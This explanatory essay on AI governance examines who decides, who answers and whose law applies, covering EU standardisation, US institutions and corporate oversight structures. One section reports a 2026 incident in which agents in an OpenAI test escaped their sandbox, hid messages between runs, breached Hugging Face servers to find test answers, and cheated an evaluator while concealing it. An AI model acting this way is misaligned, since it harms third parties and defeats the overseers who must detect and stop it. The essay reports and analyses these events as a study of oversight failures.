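# Who decides, who answers and whose law applies in AI governance

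## The decisions, the actors and three separate questions

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and private arrangements that control how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The small number of companies that train these models are called developers ("providers" in EU law). A hospital, bank or ministry that uses a model in its own work is a deployer. Other actors include outside testers, regulators, legislatures and courts, whose powers vary widely by jurisdiction.

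Disputes in AI governance are often about power even when they sound technical. Two people arguing over whether a model passed a safety test may agree about the test but disagree about who gets to act on the result, or about whether one country's verdict should count in another. The three underlying questions are who may decide, who must answer for the decision and to whom, and whose law applies.

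### Five decisions in the life of a model

A developer first decides to start a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It then decides whether its own staff may use the model for research, testing or writing code before anyone outside has seen it. Next, it decides whether to release the model, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. A deployer then decides whether to give the model a particular task. At some point somebody may decide to withdraw the model.

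| Decision | Who holds it by default | Who else may hold part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Developer | A regulator, if a statute sets conditions; an outsider to whom a contract gives a power to stop |
| Use the model internally | Developer | A regulator with a right to see risk assessments |
| Release it | Developer | A regulator or court with power to block; evaluators, as advisers |
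| Deploy it for a task | Deployer | The developer, through its terms of use; the regulator of that trade |
| Withdraw it | Developer, while it hosts the model | A regulator or court that can order withdrawal; a foreign state, on its own territory |

The middle column is shorter than most newcomers expect. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer can make nearly every decision up to release. When Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*, it used a power it already had.

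Internal use is the easiest of the five to overlook, because nothing visible happens. California is unusual in covering it. A 2025 state law requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Receiving a summary does not mean that the office has approved the use.

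A company can withdraw a model that it hosts by switching it off, but it cannot recall weights once they are public. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes also strip the guardrails from models with public weights.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of the people in the right-hand column. It argues that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups, and that no structure connects them. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn. Governments can regulate, but only inside their borders. Legislatures write the rules that give regulators their powers. Courts decide what those rules mean and who pays when something goes wrong, usually long after the original decision.

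### Three questions that come apart

Decision authority is the recognised power to approve, refuse, halt or reverse an action. Giving advice, even expert advice, does not count. Accountability roughly means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Jurisdiction is the range of people, places and matters for which a state or body may legally make rules, judge and enforce.

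In ordinary life, the answers to all three questions tend to involve the same institution, so people treat the questions as one. A city building inspector can halt work on a site, answers to the city for doing so, and applies the city's code. With advanced AI, the answers involve different institutions.

Suppose a hospital in Manchester uses a model from California to sort medical scans. Nobody disputes that the hospital decides whether to act on the model's output. But if a scan is sorted wrongly and a patient is harmed, it remains open whether the hospital, the developer or both must answer for it. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that whoever bears the consequences of an action should have the final say over it. Wang's warning about "authority without consequence" presupposes that one party can decide while another bears the consequences.

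We can also know who a company answers to without knowing who makes its decisions. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the state's frontier AI law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Attorney General is therefore one body the company must answer to, but this tells us little about which person inside the company may stop a training run. The penalty falls on the company whoever made the decision.

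A state can have clear jurisdiction over how an AI system is used but little power over its developer. A small state may regulate every business on its territory that uses a foreign chatbot, yet have no say in whether the developer trains the next version and no practical way to make the company explain itself. Most countries are in roughly this position. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* quotes a preliminary report in which a UN scientific panel described them as dependent on systems "they can't build, audit, or fully control." By contrast, the company that published a downloadable model's weights is known and may answer to a regulator at home, but it is unclear whose law governs a modified copy that a stranger runs on a rented server in a third country.

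### The legal instruments

Six kinds of instrument come up often, and they differ mainly in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the executive branch, so it reaches companies mostly through the agencies that carry it out. A successor can revoke it. Agency guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it reads a statute. A contract binds those who sign it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which it can usually drop. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that join and normally reaches companies only through each state's own law.

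Guidance can be narrower than its title. The European Commission's draft on reporting serious AI incidents applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those in sensitive uses, and leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract but concede that a developer facing a very expensive stop can withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach. Voluntary commitments are weaker still. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

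### The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026

One case raises all three questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately off, in a test environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models were running as agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps without a person approving each one. They got out of the test environment, exchanged messages between test runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, adds that agents cheated an evaluator and tried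 to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps.

The dates matter more than the technique. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of them.

- On 12 May an agent left the first note for other agents, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. An internal team saw activity of both kinds in late May.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, a detail reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
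- On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.
- From 10 July the agents turned to Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were.
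- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

So the victim found the intrusion, ended it and published it before the developer realised that its own test was the cause.

Hugging Face had authority over its own servers and used it, but it could not stop the evaluation. Only people at OpenAI could, and on 27 June some of them considered the matter and let it run. It is less clear whether the team that saw the first signs in May had the power to halt anything. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old rules were unclear. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also used its own authority to pause reinforcement learning,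 a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

The company describes its earlier choices inconsistently. The technical report, as Constantin quotes it, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post summarising that report says "should have". The difference is small for an engineer but central for a body judging the company's conduct.

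The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's board, oversaw the review, according to the company's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also invited in two outside AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their findings, including that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated. These terms excluded the late-May sightings and the question of whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

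California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. His office comes closest so far to being a body that could both question the company and punish it. Members of Congress have also demanded records, with little success.

The sharpest criticism of the UN panel concerns this gap. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained technical problem with models, and so neglects ordinary liability. OpenAI's own timeline gives this objection considerable support, since people saw warnings and let the work continue. But the objection is a little unfair to the panel, which says in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The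 panel is more worried that training may produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, in which case even a well-run company might one day face the same problem. Both concerns can be valid, and neither justifies letting accountability depend on who volunteers to accept it.

Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Meta has disclosed that its models also hacked real-world systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

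California's frontier AI law, SB 53, plainly covers OpenAI, a San Francisco company. Yet a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local writes. The law requires reports only for a short list of grave events, and KQED explains that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. California therefore had jurisdiction over the company but no duty it could enforce for this event, and no comprehensive federal AI statute fills the gap. General computer-crime law might apply. When KQED asked an expert to imagine a foreign state doing the same thing, he called it a likely crime, but his example involved human intent, and no human directed this break-in.

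Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act probably did not require a report, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market and the incident duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. His reading seems right for the model that did most of the damage, an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, which also took part and which OpenAI distinguishes from the pre-release model. Timing is another obstacle, because the EU's AI Office gained its powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers only on 2 August, after the breach was over, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

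OpenAI did file an incident report with the European Commission in a related case, after its agents took over a dormant German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it to pass messages. A spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission had explained which legal obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

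## How technical standards came to raise questions of authority

Much of the legal argument over the OpenAI incident concerned the meaning of short phrases, such as those that define a reportable event. AI laws contain many such phrases. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to carry only "acceptable" risk, and somebody has to turn these words into requirements an engineer can check. In Europe that job has gone mostly to standards bodies, which are private associations that few people outside industry have heard of.

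A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way to make, measure or manage something. A legal rule binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a decision settles a single case. For example, the law requires lifts to be safe, a standard specifies the cable strength that engineers consider safe and how to test it, and an inspector decides to shut down a particular lift. The standard alone does not oblige anyone to do anything, and the engineers who wrote it did not make the decision about that lift.

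Technical standards for lifts cause little controversy because nearly everyone agrees on what a safe lift is. But people disagree about what makes a hiring system fair and how many wrong answers a welfare office should tolerate. So when lawmakers started giving AI standards legal effect, people who had never thought about standards bodies began to ask who had put those bodies in charge.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal tests

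The early documents required very little. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its four functions are govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where a system will run and whom it may affect), measure (test for the risks) and manage (act on the results). NIST's companion profile for generative AI lets each organisation fit the work to its own needs, resources and tolerance for risk, so Wang reads NIST as leaning strongly towards the authority of deployers. A simpler reading is that NIST gave authority to no one, since a company that measures a risk carefully and then decides to accept it has still followed the framework.

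Two global standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews with which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, also lists a companion standard with requirements for the auditors. The certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, not that any given model is safe. A company that loses its certificate faces only the consequences its customers choose to impose.

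Legislators then began citing these documents in laws. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, in its original form, offered a defence to a company that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and that found and fixed its own violation. Texas included a similar defence in a 2025 law, which names NIST's generative AI profile. NIST had not changed its guidance for either state, but following it could now help a company avoid a penalty.

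The EU went much further and built standards into its law. Once passing a test has legal consequences, people want to know who runs the test and what happens to a company that fails. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. National authorities can order a failing system off the market, but they usually act after it has been sold.

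For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, technical standards can determine whether the product needs outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it has applied harmonised standards, which carry legal weight in the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes for them, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a standards committee's work programme leaves out one of those requirements, the manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessment.

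### The European mechanism

A harmonised standard acquires its legal effect in five steps.

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For AI it did so in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and later revised the request to fit the final text.
2. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that accepted, draft the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including several outside the EU. The work sits with a joint committee called JTC 21, which sends its drafts out for public comment and a vote.
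3. The Commission reviews the finished text for substance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the test is whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
4. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The reference gives the number and title, and the text itself stays with the standards bodies.
5. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements.

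In its revised request, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a standard, or part of one, covers. An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence. A provider can also ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, which is why lawyers call harmonised standards voluntary.

Few companies will want to do without the standard, because a provider would then have to persuade an authority that its accuracy is "appropriate" with no agreed way to measure it. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

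Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not match the request, or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same matter. The Act thus treats rules written by a public authority as a stopgap for rules written by private associations.

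Frontier models mostly fall outside this system of standards for now. Article 40 could also cover general-purpose models, but the request that CEN and CENELEC are working on concerns high-risk systems. Frontier developers can instead rely on a code of practice. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A developer that signs one therefore gets less protection than the maker of a high-risk system, such as a CV-sorting tool, will get from following a standard.

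### Late standards and a later law

The standards were due by August 2025, but by that spring Euronews (2025) was reporting that they would arrive in 2026, and a Commission spokesperson said that temporary alternatives were possible. Smith, whose newsletter covers the standards, blames the delay on the size of the task, the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory, and requirements in the Act with no counterpart in international work.

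ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates that last problem. Europe might have saved years by adopting it, but the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act, as Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The mismatch is not surprising, because a management standard mainly helps an organisation pursue its own aims and control its own risks, whereas the Act protects people outside the organisation.

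In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also allowed a draft to skip the final formal vote if it had done well enough in the earlier vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their warning deserves some weight because consensus is the main thing that standards bodies can offer in place of an election, whereas a ministry that acts quickly is still accountable to parliament through its minister.

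The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late standards, missing guidance and common specifications, and the slow appointment of national authorities. The timetable of the private committees writing the standards therefore helped determine when a public law would apply, though it was not the only cause of the delay. The Commission might have written common specifications instead, but it is arguable whether Article 41's conditions for doing so were met while the standards were still being drafted.

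One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed all five steps. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the provider's internal organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in a broader suite and as applying to every sector. The standards on risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité. In October the German standards institute was still selling the risk management text as a draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* shows. At the end of 2026, a provider can therefore gain a presumption that its procedures comply, but not yet that its system is accurate or fair.

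### The complaint about democracy

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, where few people had expertise in fundamental rights.

1. The Act's requirements are too open to apply without further choices.
2. Some of those choices concern values, meaning whose interests count and for how much.
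3. Providers will follow the standards in practice, so the choices will bind in practice.
4. The people who write the standards answer to no electorate, and the people affected have little say.

If all four hold, private bodies are making political decisions without a mandate.

Defenders of the system reply that experts only work out the details of goals the law has already set, and that parliaments don't want to debate details such as the format of a log file. Elected legislators chose to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they listed the high-risk uses. The Commission requests the standards, checks them and can refuse them, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object.

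The text of the Act makes the first premise hard to deny, and the third seems safe as long as following a standard remains the cheapest way to comply. The dispute is about the second and fourth premises.

The critics have good evidence on the fourth point. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies, and that chairs remind participants of the code of conduct at the start of each meeting. Neither point explains why the minutes are unpublished. The Commission also cited data protection and copyright, according to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, who opened an inquiry. Even specialists struggled to follow the work. An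 author at the AI Standards Hub writes that getting a clear picture used to require insider access to the committees, or fragments of minutes and draft work programmes.

The European Ombudsman later called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the Ombudsman formally asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but cannot compel it to comply.

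Some groups outside industry also take part in the process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that experts from ANEC, a consumer organisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. EU law gives consumer groups and trade unions a right to participate. They can argue their case, but the national standards bodies cast the votes.

### Choosing an acceptable error rate

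The second premise is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to pick out benefit payments to stop. Of 100,000 claimants, 2,000 are not entitled to their benefits. Engineers have improved the model as far as they can and can offer two settings.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims caught, out of 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Rightful claimants flagged by mistake, out of 98,000 | 9,800 | 1,960 |

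Moving from the strict to the lenient setting spares 7,840 rightful claimants from being wrongly flagged and misses 600 more improper claims. Since 7,840 divided by 600 is about 13, the lenient setting is better as long as missing one improper claim is less than about 13 times as bad as wrongly flagging one person. Experts can calculate that ratio, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether a wasted payment is five or fifty times as bad as a family losing its rent money, because that depends on what a society owes to taxpayers and to claimants.

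The Act does not settle the question either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges this. The defenders' reply therefore fails here, because experts cannot derive the error rate from the goal the law has set.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if improper claims are more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system cannot give both groups the same rate of false alarms, the same rate of misses and the same chance that a flag is correct. Somebody has to choose which of these kinds of equality to give up, because no technical design can provide all three. The committee members now drafting the standard on bias can make that choice or leave it to others.

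JTC 21's draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It assigns the policy behind those criteria to the provider's management. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning nobody has to follow it.

The critics feared that a private committee would choose the acceptable error rate, but this draft leaves the choice to the provider, the company that sells the system. That is defensible, because the document covers every kind of high-risk AI, no single error rate could suit both a welfare office and a tumour detector, and the provider knows the intended use best. But the provider also profits from the sale. The draft directs the provider to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the CEN-CENELEC text defines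 as what people currently accept as good practice. If every vendor in a market tolerates many false alarms, this requirement may do little to restrain them.

The original complaint needs amending because standards bodies leave some value choices to the regulated company, which has even less of a mandate to make them. A legislature could set the ratio for welfare claims and leave engineers to meet it. That would take the value choice out of the standard without requiring parliament to write the rest of it.

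### Legal limits on handing over public power

Courts worried about this kind of transfer long before AI. In 1958 the EU's Court of Justice decided *Meroni*. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scrap metal fund and calculate the levies that steel companies paid into it. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body to which the treaties had not assigned it.

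The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. It let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades in an emergency, because legislation had defined the power precisely and courts could review its use. Unlike that regulator, however, CEN and CENELEC are not public agencies.

Whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards is disputed. Formally, the Commission delegates nothing, since the standards are voluntary and it alone decides whether to cite them. In practice companies follow them, so the protection depends on how well the Commission checks them. The most important questions in the European Ombudsman's inquiry may therefore be those about which departments would review the AI standards, by what criteria, and whether the Commission had the expertise in-house. The final choice remains with a public institution if the Commission has that expertise, but otherwise it effectively belongs to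 JTC 21.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. The case arose after cracks appeared in a Dublin youth centre and the contractor, James Elliott Construction, blamed the stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied. The Court reasoned that although a private body writes the standard, the Commission starts, manages and monitors the process, and publication in the Official Journal gives the standard its legal effects. This reasoning supports defenders of the system, since it treats the drafters as working under public control. But the ruling also gave critics their strongest argument, that people should be able to read harmonised standards because they can normally read the law.

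Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal texts online, and an Irish group asked the European Commission for copies of standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure and overturned the refusal, as Euronews (2024) reported. The ruling gives people a way to request standards from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright in them, and standards bodies still sell them.

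Judges have a practical reason to move slowly, because applying *Meroni* strictly would put all of these standards in doubt to address a problem that is acute in only a small share of them. johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*, a law professor's commentary on the ruling, cites Commission estimates of more than 3,600 such standards, in sectors with over €1.5 trillion in annual trade.

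American law reaches a similar result through the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, it accepted a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it again upheld an arrangement in which a private company made projections and a federal agency kept the power to decide.

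In 2022 a US federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write national rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject those rules but not modify them. Congress then gave the agency that power, and courts accepted the rule-making part of the law. The European Commission would have difficulty meeting the same test. It can refuse to cite a standard from CEN and CENELEC but cannot rewrite it, and it can write a substitute only under the conditions in Article 41 of the AI Act.

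None of this applies to the NIST framework, since NIST is a public agency and its advice is voluntary. The doctrine would matter if Congress required frontier developers to pass a private body's test, or let a private auditor decide, and no official could overrule the result.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

A public standards body avoids the delegation problem, but its purpose is still open to political dispute. In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. The institute defined its concerns broadly, as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release.

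On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The standards were voluntary, so his remark makes more sense as a prediction that they would not have stayed that way. The laws in Colorado and Texas suggest that this was reasonable.

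Since its change of name, CAISI has continued to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and to evaluate whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But its stated mission no longer includes individual rights. It now includes examining foreign AI systems for security flaws and hidden influence, and resisting what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The month after the renaming, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework.

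Supporters of the change thought the earlier officials had put their politics into a technical document, and opponents thought the new officials were doing the same. Both sides were conceding that somebody has to choose which harms to measure, and that measurement science does not determine the choice. American voters at least know whom to blame for that choice, whereas the public does not know who sits on JTC 21. But no statute had created the institute or fixed its purpose, so a cabinet secretary could change that purpose by announcement. When Lutnick made the change, the body had no power to block a model under either name, though some proposals would now give it that power.

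## Decision authority: developers, deployers and AI systems

CAISI can influence a developer's decision to release a model but cannot block the release, even if it has found the model dangerous. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a congressional committee that the company works with government testers but "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems.

### Advising, deciding, vetoing and reversing

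Someone with "a say" over a model may hold any of four powers. The quickest way to tell the powers apart is to ask what happens if that person does nothing.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend for or against | The decider carries on alone |
| Decide | Choose what happens | No release, or no change to a run already under way |
| Veto | Block another person's choice | The choice stands |
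| Reverse | Undo a choice after it has taken effect | The choice stands and its effects build up |

A safety committee with a veto can block a release, but it may have no power to make staff spend six months fixing the model. The power to reverse a decision only helps if the resulting action can be undone, and publishing a model's weights cannot be undone.

### Formal and real authority

A person can hold any of these powers and still have little effect on what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

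Their model applies to a board that must choose among several projects that look identical from outside. Some would be disastrous, so an uninformed board would rather choose none. The board and the staff both study the projects. The board learns what they are worth with probability E, and the staff with probability e. An informed board picks the project it prefers. If only the staff are informed, the board accepts their recommendation, provided their interests are close enough to its own. The board's judgement therefore determines the choice with probability E, and the staff's with probability (1 − E) × e.

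Suppose the board has a one-in-ten chance (E) of understanding a proposed release and the staff have an eight-in-ten chance (e). The board's view then determines the outcome in 10% of cases and the staff's view in 72%, and in the other 18% nobody knows enough to act. The board has formal authority in every case. How much it loses by relying on the staff depends on α, the chance that the option the staff prefer is also the board's favourite. The board can expect E + (1 − E) × e × α of the full benefit, which is about 75% if α is 0.9 and 46% if α is 0.5.

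Studying harder would take more of the board's time and would also leave its staff less informed, because staff who expect the board to overrule them gain less from finding things out. In the model, their incentive to do so is proportional to 1 − E.

The model's assumption that ignorance leads to inaction does not hold in AI development, because a training run or an evaluation already under way continues if the people with authority over it don't know of a reason to stop it. This happened at OpenAI in early July 2026, when the leaders who could have kept the evaluations off did not know about the agents' message board.

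### What control requires

By Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, control exists only if identifiable people and institutions can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to step in. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this institutional control and distinguish it from technical control, which is the ability to monitor the system and shut it down. If a system has a shutdown button but nobody feels entitled to press it, there is only technical control.

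They put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, and want the answers in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for a yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can that person do about a disagreement?
3. What happens once AI builds AI too fast for anyone to check?

An answer counts only if it names a person with the power to decide, gives a date and a number that someone else could measure, and describes a stop that the organisation has used or has tested under independent observation. If the organisation has done neither, admitting this is also acceptable. The number they find most telling is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean that the supervisors are alert or that the earlier work was careless.

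This test exposes empty statements well, because vague support for safety contains no names or dates. Its weakness is the requirement to name a person, since people who expect personal blame have a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The paper acknowledges this risk and proposes judging whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, whatever the outcome. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. The paper also proposes an outside supervisor with the power to call a stop and two published clocks, one for building a model and one for checking it, but the three questions can be used without either.

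### Who can stop a release

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement of the leading companies. It is a public benefit corporation, so its charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Under the original plan, set out in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it.

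Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust would elect most of the board.

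Anthropic says its trustees can choose directors, remove them and give advice, but none of these powers lets them block a release that the executives favour. According to Wang, the company's safety policy relies on executive approval, with outside review in some cases. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the executives, or replace the directors with others who would, and the model might be out by then.

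Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on unpublished terms. If Mowshowitz is right, that suspicion was at least partly justified. The structure protects the company from outside investors who want faster returns but does little to restrain the founders.

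OpenAI's structure gives an oversight body something closer to a veto. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Management makes day-to-day decisions. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and company leaders decide.

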